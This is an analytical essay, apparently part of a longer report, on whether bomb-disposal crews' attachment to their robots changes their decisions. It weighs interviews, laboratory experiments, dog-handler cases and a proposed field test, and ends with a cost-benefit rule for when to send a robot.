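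She also tells Lin that she counts self-extension as a form of attachment. This makes her warning harder to assess, because self-extension and companionship could affect a decision in opposite ways. An operator who loves a robot as a companion might want to keep it away from the bomb. Operators who thought of the robot as their hands told Carpenter that they sometimes blamed themselves when it failed, even if the fault was mechanical. If operators feel responsible when the team leader has to walk to the bomb instead, they have a reason to keep using the robot for as long as possible and to risk it more freely.

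### Jokes, manners and belief

The argument that attachment is dangerous is based largely on how soldiers talk. But someone who says "C'mon honey" to a robot need not believe that it can hear him, let alone that sending it to be destroyed would wrong it. Carpenter observed that her participants generally knew what they were doing when they treated a robot as a person, and did it with humour. She suggests that some uses of "he" and "she" may be only for convenience.

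She explains the pattern by citing Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who studied how people behave towards computers. They used the term "ethopoeia" for responding to a thing as if it were human while knowing that it doesn't warrant such treatment. In one of the experiments behind this idea, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different one did, as if they were being polite to it. When the researchers suggested this, the participants firmly denied it, and none of them thought that a computer had feelings.

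This research partly supports the view that robots are just tools. If people can be polite to a desktop computer without believing anything odd about it, Brady's endearments are poor evidence that he thought he owed Elly anything. But Brady knew he was sweet-talking a machine, as a driver does when he pleads with a car to start, whereas the computer users didn't know they were being polite and wrongly denied it. If some of a technician's responses to a robot are automatic in this way, he may also be wrong when he says they didn't affect his decisions.

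More recent experiments cast doubt on how far the automatic response extends. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, directly replicated the original study and found that people no longer treated the computer as if it were human. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that grew out of this work.) Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness for robots and found that participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers had changed the setting and materials to suit.

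Carpenter's participants tended to name a robot and grow fond of it as they spent time with it, and Jed said that affection grew as the robot did more of the work that could have killed the technicians. This fondness for one machine with a history is probably separate from automatic politeness towards machines in general. If that politeness wears off with familiarity, bomb technicians should be among the first to lose it, since they use the same machine for months, but their fondness for the machine can still grow. Heyselaar's result is therefore not much comfort to an officer who is worried about attachment.

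### Can technicians know what moved them?

Even honest people often misjudge what caused their choices, and a bomb technician has extra reasons to misreport whether attachment to a robot affected his. Carpenter took her title from a Navy EOD creed in which the "quiet professional" promises never to fail those who depend on him. A technician who admitted holding back a robot because he was fond of it would be telling a stranger that he had put a teammate at risk for a machine, in a field where many people know one another.

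Her participants were also proud of being able to put feelings aside. Marcus, an Air Force sergeant, said that technicians "overly compartmentalize" and that he tended to feel the stress of a mission after it was over. If that is right, it supports the view that attachment does no harm, because technicians would feel sad about a robot too late for it to affect their decisions. But it also makes Marcus's account less reliable, because someone who is good at not noticing his emotions during a mission can't be very sure afterwards that they played no part.

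Having a second person code the transcripts guards against Carpenter misreading an answer, but the answer itself may be mistaken. Her recruiting flier, which invited people to take part in a study of "human-robot teams", might also have attracted technicians who already thought of the robot as a sort of teammate, or encouraged them to talk that way. That would exaggerate the affection in her interviews. It would also make operators' reports that their decisions were unaffected slightly more persuasive, since they would have come from some of the fonder operators.

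The small sample is a simpler problem. If one technician in 20 had at some time kept a robot out of danger because he liked it, a random sample of 23 technicians would include none of these people about 31 percent of the time (0.95^23 ≈ 0.31). Carpenter's sample was not random, and she may not have asked everyone about this. Her interviews therefore make it unlikely that sparing robots was routine among American bomb technicians, but they can't rule out a rare effect, which in bomb disposal could still kill someone. She makes a similar concession, writing that her findings "indicate relationships, not empirical certainties".

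Carpenter also thinks the robots' inability to respond to anyone may be an important reason operators saw them as tools. Her participants' detachment may owe as much to the shortcomings of these robots as to the operators' professionalism. A reliable robot that walked on legs or answered when spoken to would be a harder test of that detachment.

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on self-report by using implicit tests, which measure reaction times. Participants usually sort pictures and words as quickly as they can using two keys. If they are faster when robpictures of robots share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, they presumably view robots favourably, whatever they say about them. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) adapts a robot version of this test to measure unconscious evaluations of two remotely piloted machines.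 The paper's reasoning is that soldiers must decide quickly whether a battlefield robot is an ally or a liability, while most research on whether they accept robots relies on self-report alone.

Studies of other robots suggest that people's stated opinions of robots can differ from their scores on implicit measures. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, tested 53 people and found a weak negative relationship between the two. *Judging Robot Ability* (2024) found that people who had already formed a strong impression of a robot gave too much weight to later signs of competence when they stated their opinion, but their implicit impressions did not show this bias.

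A mismatch between the two measures does not prove that the implicit score is the true one. They may reflect different things, or one of them may be noisy. A favourable reaction to a picture of a robot also does not show what an operator would decide when dealing with a bomb. Brady might well have sorted Elly with the pleasant words faster than anyone else in his unit and still sent the robot to pull on the device.

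## The case that a bond with a machine helps the team

Brady's fondness for Elly didn't stop him from sending it to pull on bombs, and it may have helped the team, since he also washed the robot between missions. People who see attachment as useful expect a crew that likes its robot to look after it, learn its quirks and work together more closely, so they would shape the bond instead of trying to prevent it. Their main evidence comes from a laboratory experiment with toy robots and from the military's experience with dogs.

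### Toy robots and water bottles

Sangseok You and Lionel Robert ran the experiment at a university in the American Midwest and reported it in *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams* (2017). They put 114 people, with an average age of 23, into 57 teams of two strangers. Each person had a remote-controlled robot made from a Lego Mindstorms kit, which could grip small objects and said "Okay" when it picked up or released a bottle. The task was a relay along a cardboard course about three metres long. One teammate used their robot to carry five small water bottles around cones to the halfway point, and the other took them to the finish. Everyone received $20, and the fastest team won another $100.

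Sangseok You and Lionel Robert tried to induce attachment in two ways. In one, participants built the head of their own robot and fitted it to the body, which took eight and a half minutes on average. This was meant to make them see the robot as an extension of themselves and so become attached to it. In the other, participants chose a team name, put on basketball jerseys and dressed their robots in infant clothes with the same university name on the front. Fourteen teams only built, 14 only chose a name and dressed up, 14 did both, and 15 did neither.

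After some practice, each team did one timed run, saw its time and filled in a questionnaire. You and Robert measured performance by the run's time in seconds. To measure attachment, they asked participants to rate seven statements, such as "This robot is dear to me", on a five-point scale, and averaged the two teammates' scores. They measured "viability", the members' wish to stay together as a team, with five statements on a six-point scale, including "I would prefer to continue working in this team including the robots".

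Both treatments increased attachment, with a coefficient of 0.31 for building the robot and 0.43 for the team name and uniforms. You and Robert report standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship and values near 1 or −1 mean a very strong one. Combining the treatments added nothing beyond their separate effects. More attached teams also finished sooner (−0.34) and were keener to stay together (0.47). The average time was 259 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a team whose attachment was one standard deviation above average finished about 17 seconds faster than average.

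It is less clear that attachment made the teams faster. In their experiment, You and Robert assigned the treatments at random, but they could not assign attachment itself. Participants also knew their times when they rated their robots, so a fast time could have made them fonder of the robots.

The treatments' effects on speed don't settle whether attachment made teams faster. Teams that built their robots were no faster than teams that didn't, but if You and Robert's model is right, building should have saved only about ten seconds, too little to detect reliably with 57 teams. Teams with names and uniforms were about 33 seconds faster, by a rough calculation from the published correlations, and attachment to the robot would account for less than half of that. The two people on each team may have cooperated better because they had chosen a name together. *Trusting Robots in Teams*, You and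 Robert's report on a similar experiment with 54 teams, found that building a robot increased trust in it and that teams with more trust in their robots performed better, but it also leaves open whether the trust caused the better performance.

The attachment was also weak, averaging 2.82 out of 5, slightly below the neutral midpoint, after no more than half an hour of driving. Yet University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* quotes You as saying that people perform better when they have "strong emotional attachment" to their robots, and that companies such as Amazon should encourage some attachment. You and Robert did not let participants trade robots, so the study could not show whether another unit would have worked just as well.

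Above all, the task involved no danger, and the worst possible outcome was a slow time. Participants never had to choose between a robot and a person, or send a robot somewhere it might not come back from. They also had little to supervise, because they controlled every movement themselves. The task required none of the four decisions that make up operational judgment. At most, the experiment suggests that attached operators drive better. That would help in bomb disposal, where the team leader may have to approach the bomb on foot if the robot gets stuck. But a crew could drive its favourite robot well and still hold it back from a bomb.

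### A bond that leaves out the teammate

A bond with a robot can also weaken the cohesion it is supposed to build. In *Subgroup Formation in Human–Robot Teams*, You and Robert (2019) used the same relay with 44 teams from a larger project, some of which may have been among the original 57. They asked people how close they felt to their teammate and to their robot. If a team's members felt closer on average to their robots than to each other, they classed the team as split into subgroups of one person and one robot.

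The more participants saw the robot as part of themselves, the more likely their team was to split. An increase of one standard deviation in this feeling roughly quadrupled the odds. Split teams rated their teamwork lower if they identified strongly with their robots and higher if their members identified strongly with the whole team. Teams with lower ratings were slower. Here too, participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so annoyance with a clumsy teammate may have made some of them feel closer to the robot.

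You and Robert also cite Carpenter's dissertation as evidence that attachment made bomb technicians hesitant to deploy their robots and made their teams less effective. Her participants reported no such effect, so the press's misreading of her work has evidently spread to research papers.

In a follow-up, You and Robert asked 112 managers of people who work with robots how to keep human colleagues on good terms. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *It's complicated* (2022), the managers recommended training, leadership and better communication, and some organised picnics, sports events and shared breaks. A bomb-disposal team that already sleeps in one truck probably doesn't need more time together. But both experiments suggest that it matters whether the robot belongs to the team or to one person, because identifying with the team went with better results than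 identifying with one's own machine. An army that wanted to encourage attachment would do better to let the whole crew name and decorate the robot, as Connor's team did with Danielle, than to let one driver treat it as his own.

You and Robert themselves warn managers not to let the bond become too strong. They suggest rotating robots between teams, so that no team thinks of a robot as its own, and making the robots look more like machines than like people or pets. But an operator who keeps changing robots never gets to know one well.

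### What handlers learn from one dog

The value of knowing one partner well is clearer with dogs. *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together* (Cohen, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) points out that in security screening, dog handlers often work only with specific dogs, while X-ray operators rotate between machines. An X-ray operator can expect much the same from every scanner. The bomb-disposal robots in Carpenter's interviews fall in between, since crews could replace them but disliked having to learn a new robot's quirks.

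A handler has to notice small changes in how a dog behaves when it picks up a scent. Handlers who overlook these signs typically miss targets, according to *You Are Not My Handler!* (2018). For that study, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray trained nine dogs for three months to find tiger droppings, then tested each dog with its trainer and with a stranger who had similar experience. The stranger had received notes on every dog and practised with them for about half an hour. The dogs found significantly more targets with the trainer and were less distracted, and three dogs found nothing with the stranger. Over four sessions, the dogs improved with the trainer but not with the stranger.

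The experiment was small and compared only two handlers, neither a professional. The three dogs that found nothing were among the four that worked with the stranger first, so the order of the tests may explain part of the difference. Despite these limits, Jamieson and colleagues doubt that two weeks is always enough time for a dog and a new handler, although the Belgian military considers them fully operational by then. A broader review, *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century*, describes growing evidence that the quality of the bond affects both partners' success and well-being.

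Much of this benefit depends on the dog's willingness to work for its handler, whereas a robot works the same way for anyone who has the controller. So only the human's knowledge carries over to robots. After months with one machine, an operator may know how its arm drifts or which sound comes before a fault. He learns this by spending time with the robot, whether or not he is fond of it. An army could get the benefit by keeping the same robot with the same crew, although this is also likely to make the crew fond of it.

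### Risks that handlers take for their dogs

Dog handlers have risked their lives for their animals. Stars and Stripes tells the story of Marc Whittaker, an American military policeman in Afghanistan, and his bomb-sniffing German shepherd, Anax. When insurgents opened fire and there was no cover, Whittaker thought, "I have to protect Anax". He was wearing body armour and the dog was not, so he put himself between Anax and the bullets. A bullet still shattered Anax's leg, and when Whittaker headed for a mud building, he noticed that the dog was no longer beside him, went back and dragged him inside.

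The military had told Whittaker to regard Anax as equipment. An officer at US Central Command said of working dogs that "the canine is expendable; that's why it's there". Fox News reports a similar case from July 2012, when a handler named Daniel was caught in an ambush. He squeezed his dog Oogie into a shallow trench and threw himself on top, although his Army training had taught him that it was better for a dog to step on a bomb than for a soldier to.

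These accounts are much stronger evidence than Singer's story of the soldier who ran out to retrieve a robot, because Whittaker and Daniel are named and describe what they were thinking. Their accounts show that a soldier can knowingly put himself in danger for something the army counts as equipment.

However, Whittaker's attachment did not affect all his decisions in the same way. He prayed that Anax would find nothing each time he sent him to search for a bomb, but he still sent him. Protecting a dog also doesn't always mean taking a risk. Newman (2013), in *Air Force MWD team saves the lives of Army Soldiers*, describes a handler, Dontarie Russ, who came under fire in Afghanistan, ordered his dog to lie down and immediately fired back. This is an official Air Force article about a man nominated for a medal, so it shows a handler doing what the service would want. None of these stories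 shows how often handlers put themselves in danger for a dog.

A robot cannot suffer and is easier to replace than a dog, so robot crews who understand the difference should run into gunfire less often than dog handlers. Still, Whittaker's story shows that attachment can harm an army even when nobody dies. Anax survived, but Whittaker said he would not deploy as a dog handler again: "I can't go through what I did."

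### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of autonomous systems, much as they handle military dogs. Wood is mainly concerned with AI whose decisions people cannot fully explain or predict, such as software that selects targets. Calling the soldier a "user" suggests a simple tool that always does what it is told. Wood rejects other writers' comparison of such systems to child soldiers, because using children in war raises moral and legal problems and because children are too unpredictable. Military thinkers also speak of "centaurs", in which human and machine work as one, an idea close to self-extension. Wood finds this more useful, but objects that it hides the machine's ability to do things its operator did not intend. The handler model instead treats the machine as separate from the soldier.

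On Wood's account, a handler's trust comes from familiarity. He cannot see into the dog's mind, but he gets a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants soldiers to develop the same feel for an AI system, and gives them duties at each stage of its use:

- **Training.** Handlers should be there while developers train the system. They should learn what data it is trained on, see what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or "break" it.
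- **Deployment.** The handler judges whether using the system in a particular situation would be safe and lawful, and halts a strike if it would not. He is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for what happens after he takes off the muzzle.
- **Repair.** Handlers should help technicians find faults after a mission and have a say in any retraining.

Most of these duties require a handler to know the machine well, but none clearly requires him to be attached to it. Wood hopes the long partnership will also create camaraderie, with some moral trust as well as performance trust. But Wood concedes that even pet owners are not always good at predicting what their animals will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

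The comparison with dogs has several limits. A dog's mistake is usually confined to one animal in one situation, but the same AI may run on many networked machines, so a single error can spread to all of them. Wood concludes that handlers must keep much closer control over AI than over dogs. A dog may also fail because it is afraid or frenzied, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, electronic jamming or training data that an enemy has tampered with. A handler who has learned to read one machine's behavior may therefore get no warning of a fault in the software the whole fleet shares.

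Machines are also replaceable in a way that dogs are not. Wood expects soldiers to bond less strongly with machines than with animals, but warns that their bonds with machines could still become too strong. Valuing a machine above human safety, including their own, would defeat much of the purpose of having it. Wood supports the warning with the stories of Scooby-Doo and Singer's soldier, both from the Live Science article. Whittaker and Daniel would have been better examples of the danger, although what they protected was alive.

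### Teaching crews that a robot is replaceable

One objection to encouraging a bond is that maintaining a robot may make it harder to lose. You and Robert had participants build part of a robot because they expected the time and effort to create attachment. Cleaning and repairing a robot also take time and effort, so the crew that maintains its robot best may least want to see it blown up. You and Robert acknowledge that people who bond strongly with an object can feel a loss when separated from it, and that a team may perform worse when it has to work with other robots.

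Wood accepts that a bond strong enough for good teamwork will generally make it harder to give up the machine. To address this, Wood argues that training must treat replaceability as a central principle, so that soldiers learn from the start that another machine can do the same job.

Wood also suggests separating the AI from its body. A handler would train with a particular program, which the army would load into a vehicle before the mission. The handler could treat the vehicle as expendable, because the program would survive if the vehicle were destroyed. This might work for a robot whose character lies in its software. It would not have helped the technician who wanted Scooby-Doo back much, because he was attached to the machine itself. It would also leave the handler attached to the program, which the army might have to replace.

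Wood reports no trial of replaceability training and presents the handler model as a sketch for soldiers and policymakers to develop. Wood expects that each new generation of soldiers will still have to find the right balance between bonding and detachment. The researchers You and Robert also did not test their proposal to rotate robots.

Dog handlers' experience is not encouraging, since Whittaker and Daniel had both heard that their dogs were expendable and shielded them anyway. But it is much harder to believe that a dog is expendable than that a robot is. Whittaker knew that no other dog would be Anax, whereas a robot crew can watch an identical machine do the same work the next day. Connor's team seems to have easily accepted that a robot could be replaced when it voted on a name for Danielle's successor.

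Researchers could test the training by giving it to randomly chosen crews and comparing them with untrained crews. They would need to measure both how readily each crew sent its robot into danger and how well it maintained the robot. If the trained crews risked their robots more freely but stopped looking after them, the training would have removed the benefit of attachment along with the harm.

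## Do people take risks to spare a robot?

Training crews to see a robot as replaceable is only worthwhile if they would otherwise put people in danger to save one. The three views of attachment imply different behaviour. If attachment is dangerous, a crew with a favourite robot should send it forward less often and approach bombs themselves more often. If attachment is harmless play, the crew should send its favourite as readily as any other robot. People who consider attachment useful expect the crew to take better care of the robot and still send it.

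Studies of this question vary in how closely they resemble a real decision. The least realistic ask people how they feel when they see someone damage a robot. Studies that pose hypothetical choices are a little closer, and experiments in which people believe they are about to hit a real robot in front of them are closer still. In simulations, participants make repeated choices and have to deal with the results. A choice can lead to the loss of a robot or a life only in the field.

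### Anger on a robot's behalf

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 people one of three roughly 35-second videos of robot abuse. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot. Software read the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams, and the viewers then rated their own anger and guilt.

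Abuse of the spider made viewers least angry, with an average rating of 3.04, against 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Guilt was also lowest for the spider, at 2.70, against 3.46 for the two-legged robot and 3.15 for the humanoid, although the difference between the spider and the humanoid could be due to chance. Viewers' faces showed the most anger at the abuse of the two-legged robot, which they also found the eeriest.

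Of the three robots, the spider is the most like a field robot. It lost its legs in much the same way as the mine-clearing robot in Arizona whose test a colonel stopped as "inhumane". One of Yang's viewers reacted more like that robot's designer, calling the scene "excellent training on how a robot can still function despite damage". Others felt sorry for the spider and called their own reaction irrational. So a machine without a face can get some sympathy, but apparently less than one with a more human shape. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues used existing videos in which both the robot and the abuse differed.

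The viewers could not help the robots, and the people in the videos had no good reason to hurt them. Someone angered by pointless destruction may not object to sending a robot to a bomb so that a colleague can stay in the truck.

### Choices on paper

In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy* (Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić, 2024), 220 online participants decided whether to help a robot, though only by clicking. They saw a picture of the robot, called Kuri, with captions in which it tried to shop for groceries while its vision failed. At each of 24 steps the robot asked for help, and the participant answered yes or no. One group read sad captions ("It is so scary not to be able to see anything at all"), another read funny ones and a third read neutral ones.

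People who read the sad version helped for longer before first refusing than the neutral group did. Their odds of helping at every step were 3.29 times those of the neutral group. If a quarter of the neutral group had helped throughout, for example, just over half of the sad group would have done so.

However, the sad version did not raise the total number of times people helped, once Frederiksen and colleagues counted those who refused and later changed their minds. Nor did it affect how much empathy participants reported in a questionnaire. Helping also required no sacrifice, since everyone had to go through all 24 steps whatever they clicked. The sad story delayed people's first refusal, but there is no sign that it would have made them give up anything for the robot.

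Participants who said they were familiar with robots were more willing to help. This is weak evidence against the idea that experience makes people less sympathetic to robots, because familiarity reported in an online survey is very different from months of bomb disposal with one machine.

In the Radboud University study *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), the behavioural scientist Sari Nijssen and her colleagues gave participants moral dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of wounded people. The individual was a human, a robot with human traits or a robot presented as a simple machine. The more human the robot seemed, the harder participants found the dilemma. They were less likely to sacrifice a robot if they had read that it was conscious, with its own thoughts, pain and emotions.

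The university says in summary that people are prepared, under certain conditions, to save a robot at the cost of human lives. But its account gives no proportions, and "less likely" could mean that the share of people who would sacrifice the robot fell from 95 percent to 85, or from 60 to 30. An army could probably accept the first result, at least in a questionnaire, but the second would be a reason to rethink how it designs and presents its robots.

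In Nijssen's research, how people treat a robot seems to depend more on the feelings they attribute to it than on its looks. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (Mamak, 2021) quotes the conclusion of her research paper that people spare robots when they attribute "affective capacities" to them, meaning the ability to feel. The evidence on appearance is less consistent. According to *A 'sweet' robot?*, an IO+ interview with Nijssen, adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but a human appearance made them distrustful when their own life needed saving. In her experiments, children shared more stickers with a robot if they thought it was behaving like a human, whatever it looked like.

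If a robot's perceived feelings matter more than its looks, a crew could want to spare even a robot with tracks and a claw once they believe it can suffer. But nobody tells bomb technicians that their robot feels pain, and all of Carpenter's participants defined their robots as some kind of tool or machine.

The participants' answers were also not necessarily a mistake. They had read that the robot was conscious and could suffer, and if they accepted this, they were weighing one victim's pain against the lives of others. Mamak calls the results alarming because the law puts human life first. But he accepts that if moral standing depends on a being's qualities, it seems appropriate to treat a robot that really was like a human as an equal. The dilemmas therefore show what people think they would owe to a machine with feelings, but they provide little evidence about attachment, since the participants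 had no history with the robot and no reason to prefer it to another one like it.

### An order to hit the robot

Kate Darling's advice about how to introduce robots draws on an experiment with a toy robot. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small robotic insect. The experimenter then gave each person a mallet and told them to strike the robot. The researchers measured how long each person took to strike after the instruction ended. If someone refused, they entered a time one second longer than the longest they had measured.

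Some participants saw the toy scurry about, and others saw it lie still. Before the order to strike, about a third of the participants read a short text about "Frank", who was friendly but easily distracted, liked to play and had red as his favourite colour. Another third read about an unnamed "object" that had been around the lab for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing.

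People who had read nothing waited 3.53 seconds on average, compared with 5.44 for those who had read about Frank and 6.06 for those who had read about the unnamed object. The difference between the two stories was not reliable. Frank's story combined a name with a personality, so the experiment can't show the effect of a name alone. But people hesitated at least as long over an unnamed object with a past. An army that issued its robots under serial numbers and stopped crews from naming them might therefore do little to reduce hesitation. The mission record painted on Scooby-Doo's head could have had as much effect as the name.

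The evidence for these effects is weaker than the averages suggest. Darling and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. The effects of both stories were barely statistically significant, and would not have been with two-sided tests. The clearest effect was for the motionless toy, which people took 6.45 seconds to hit when given a story and 2.58 seconds without one. When the toy moved, the times were 5.05 and 4.44 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

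That is surprising because movement strongly contributes to making objects seem alive. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants may have disliked insects, or that the stories led them to expect more than the toy's simple movements. Field robots also move and often disappoint their users, so the moving toy is the better guide to how stories might affect a crew.

The experiment gives more convincing evidence about why people hesitated to hit the robot. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire that included a measure of "empathic concern", the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those in the upper half on this measure waited 6.39 seconds and those in the lower half 3.55. Among people who saw the motionless toy, empathic concern went with longer hesitation if they had read a story (a correlation of 0.37) but not if they hadn't (−0.12). If people had hesitated only because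 the robot looked valuable, their compassion should have made no difference. One participant explained the delay by writing "I had sympathy with him".

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had earlier asked people to strike a robot after interacting with it. According to Darling and colleagues' summary, people hit the robot fewer times if it had behaved intelligently. A serious alternative explanation is that the intelligent robot seemed more expensive, so people were more reluctant to damage it.

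Bartneck's team had treated people's readiness to harm a robot as a sign of whether they saw it as a living being, but did not ask them. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, point out that Bartneck later conceded there was no evidence for this assumption and said he had made it to stimulate discussion. Riddoch and Cross decided to ask their own participants, 65 people aged 18 to 83 living in Glasgow. Each spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which did tai chi, played an imaginary saxophone and asked them what to put on a shopping list. Later, the experimenter handed them safety goggles and a mallet and told them to give the robot "one hard hit on the head", but stopped them as soon as they stood up to do it, because Pepper was too expensive to hit.

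In the interviews that followed, some people's reasons for hesitating suggested that they saw Pepper as a social being. Others were worried about the cost, could not believe the part involving the mallet, or needed a moment to take in the instruction. The experimenter's authority also played a part. People evidently keep thinking about a machine's price even when they are reassured about damage, since the experimenter had just said that Pepper was one of ten specially designed robots, shatterproof and easy to repair.

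A few seconds' delay is therefore a poor measure of affection. It also matters little in bomb disposal, which already involves a lot of waiting, although it could matter to a soldier under fire. A more basic limitation of the mallet experiments is that hitting the robot helped nobody. Participants had to damage it because a researcher told them to, whereas a bomb technician who sends a robot to be blown up is protecting a colleague.

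### The Air Force Academy simulation

James Wen, with colleagues at the US Air Force Academy and Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia, studied whether feelings for a robot change what people do during a task. Wen, Stewart and colleagues presented *He who hesitates is lost (...in thoughts over a robot)* at a conference in Washington in April 2018. *Band of brothers and bolts*, which followed in October, argues that earlier researchers had taken their measurements only at the end of an experiment. Wen and colleagues instead recorded participants' actions over time to distinguish a passing feeling from a lasting change in behaviour.

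The University of South Australia (2019) describes, in general terms, a study in which two groups carried out simulated tasks, one with a personified robot and the other with a plain one. People with the personified robot were 12 percent less likely to put it in danger of destruction. They were also more sensitive to its health and to the possibility of seeing it "killed". Participants who used their robot sparingly or not at all achieved about as much overall as the others, because they worked harder.

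This is the only one of these experiments in which sparing a robot clearly left people worse off, so it is the best experimental support for the view that attachment is dangerous, though that support is thin. The 12 percent figure comes from the university's publicity, while the abstract of *Band of brothers and bolts* gives no figure and calls the results "preliminary". Neither document states how many people took part, what their tasks were or how the researchers personified the robot.

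It isn't clear whether the 12 percent is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If people with the plain robot put it in danger at half of their opportunities, the rate with the personified robot would be 44 percent on the first reading and 38 percent on the second. Wen and colleagues call the effect on behaviour significant, but without the number of participants or a margin of error, a reader can't judge how large it is.

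The two documents also differ in emphasis on whether the mission suffered. The abstract warns that empathy may affect "the ability to fulfill a mission", while the university reports similar overall achievement. Both could be right, since extra effort may have made up for the idle robot in the simulation but might not do so for a crew that is exhausted or short of time.

Billinghurst said that participants with the personified robot "were willing to take more personal risks". Nobody could be hurt in the simulation, so the risk can only have been to their progress in the task or to their on-screen representation. The university explains their "self-sacrifice" as working harder. People take chances in a game that they would not take near a real bomb. The simulation still captures the relevant trade-off, because participants took on a burden themselves to keep the robot out of danger.

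The publicity went further than the study, as it had with Carpenter's interviews. Australia's Science Channel's *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates* (2019) is a lightly edited version of an article from the university's newsroom. In the original, "they", meaning the participants, were more sensitive to the robot's health. The new version replaces "they" with "troops", and its headline describes them as being in physical danger. Neither version says that the participants had ever worked with a field robot.

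Wen and colleagues also varied personification rather than attachment. They presented the robot as if it were a person, and participants may have been just as protective of any other robot presented that way. A crew that has worked with one machine for a year could feel more strongly about it, and would also know much better what it is for.

### Choices in the field

Carpenter's technicians, who worked with real bombs, reported that attachment to their robots did not affect their decisions, and Kolb's survey suggests the same. The evidence for an effect is a few rescue stories that leave out the soldier's reasons, and the example of dog handlers, who were protecting a living animal.

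The simplest explanation for the difference between the laboratory and field findings is that people act on their sympathy when doing so takes little effort or risk. A participant who spares a toy insect loses a few seconds, and one who spares a simulated robot has to work harder. A team leader who spares a robot may have to walk up to a bomb. If sympathy has a roughly fixed strength, it should affect the first two decisions but be far too weak to change the third.

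Another possibility is that attachment affects technicians' decisions without their noticing. A 12 percent reduction would mean that a technician sent the robot to 44 devices instead of 50. He would probably have a plausible reason for each of the other six, such as a weak battery or rough ground. He could then sincerely tell Carpenter that his fondness for the robot had never made a difference.

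But his teammates would have watched him make six long walks that he could have avoided, and at least one of them would very likely have objected. An effect as large as the one in the simulation is therefore unlikely in bomb disposal. A much smaller one, perhaps a single unnecessary walk in a career, could go unnoticed. A small effect is even more plausible when no one's life is at stake and the team loses only some information by sparing the robot.

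### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would need working bomb technicians, robots they had known for months and a real chance of losing those robots. Each team could train for equal hours with two identical robots but keep only one as its own, to name, decorate and repair. The team would know the quirks of both, so the experiment could separate fondness from skill. Before the test, researchers could offer to replace the team's own robot with a new one in equally good condition. A team that refused, or asked for something extra in return, would be attached in the strict sense.

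In the test, the researchers would randomly assign the team one of the two robots. The explosive charges could destroy the robot, but the researchers would guarantee an identical replacement by the next morning, so the team would have no reason to protect it because of its price or the wait for a new one. The researchers could not expose anyone to a live bomb, but going in place of the robot would still mean an unpleasant walk in a heavy protective suit. Instructors could also declare the team leader "killed", with a probability that the team knew in advance, and count it against a qualification that the team cared about.

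The researchers could vary the danger to the robot and the danger to the person separately, to measure how much extra risk to its leader a team accepts to keep a robot away from the device. Teams should accept the same risk for both robots if attachment is harmless, and more for the one they had named if it is dangerous. Some tasks should put only the robot at risk, to test whether teams would hold it back even when no person would have to go instead. The researchers should also record how well teams drove and maintained each robot. If a team drove its own robot better and sent it just as readily as the other, that would support the view that attachment is useful.

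The experiment would have to be fairly large. If teams sent the less familiar companion robot 90 percent of the time and their own robot 12 percent less often, they would send their own about 79 percent of the time. The researchers would need around 175 decisions with each robot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and more if each team made several decisions, because decisions by the same team tend to be similar. Carpenter needed six months to find 23 technicians to interview, so only an armed force could realistically run such a test.

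Mission records would be a cheaper source of evidence, and they concern real bombs. When an explosion destroys a robot that a team has had for a long time, researchers could check whether the team sends the replacement forward more readily and walks up to fewer devices itself. If so, the team may have been sparing the old robot. But the team might also send the new robot less because it hasn't learned the robot's quirks, which could hide the effect. Researchers could wait until the team knew the new robot as well as the old one, but by then the team might be fond of it too.

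## Is reluctance to lose a robot affection or replacement cost?

A crew can protect its robot without being fond of it. Robots may be so scarce that losing this one means months without any. The crew may know how it drives and where it fails, and replacing it would mean learning what Brady called "a whole new robot". They may also expect that without the robot, one of them will have to go forward instead. In each case they will look after the robot, hold it back from doubtful jobs and make an effort to recover it, just as an affectionate crew would.

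### When to send the robot

A simple rule helps to separate these motives. A crew that weighs costs against benefits should send the robot if

q(C + G + S) < B

Here q is the chance of losing the robot on the job, and C is its price. G is the harm from being without it until a replacement is working, including the jobs the crew turns down and any danger to people who do the robot's work in the meantime. S measures affection as the extra sum the crew would in effect give up to keep this robot instead of an equally good one. B is the benefit of sending it.

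Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has a 30 percent chance of being lost, that it costs $20,000, and that waiting for a replacement would cost the crew another $50,000. Without affection, sending it costs an average of 0.3 × $70,000, or $21,000. If the robot spares a person a 1 percent risk of death, and the army values a life at $10 million, the benefit is $100,000. Affection would reverse the choice only if its dollar value, S, exceeded about $263,000, more than 13 times the price of the robot.

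The decision is much closer for a supply run worth $25,000 with nobody's life at stake. The benefit is only slightly more than the $21,000 the crew can expect to lose, so S need only exceed about $13,000 for them to hold the robot back. Affection therefore matters most when no life is at stake. A technician who truthfully says he always sent his robot to the bomb could still have held it back from less important jobs.

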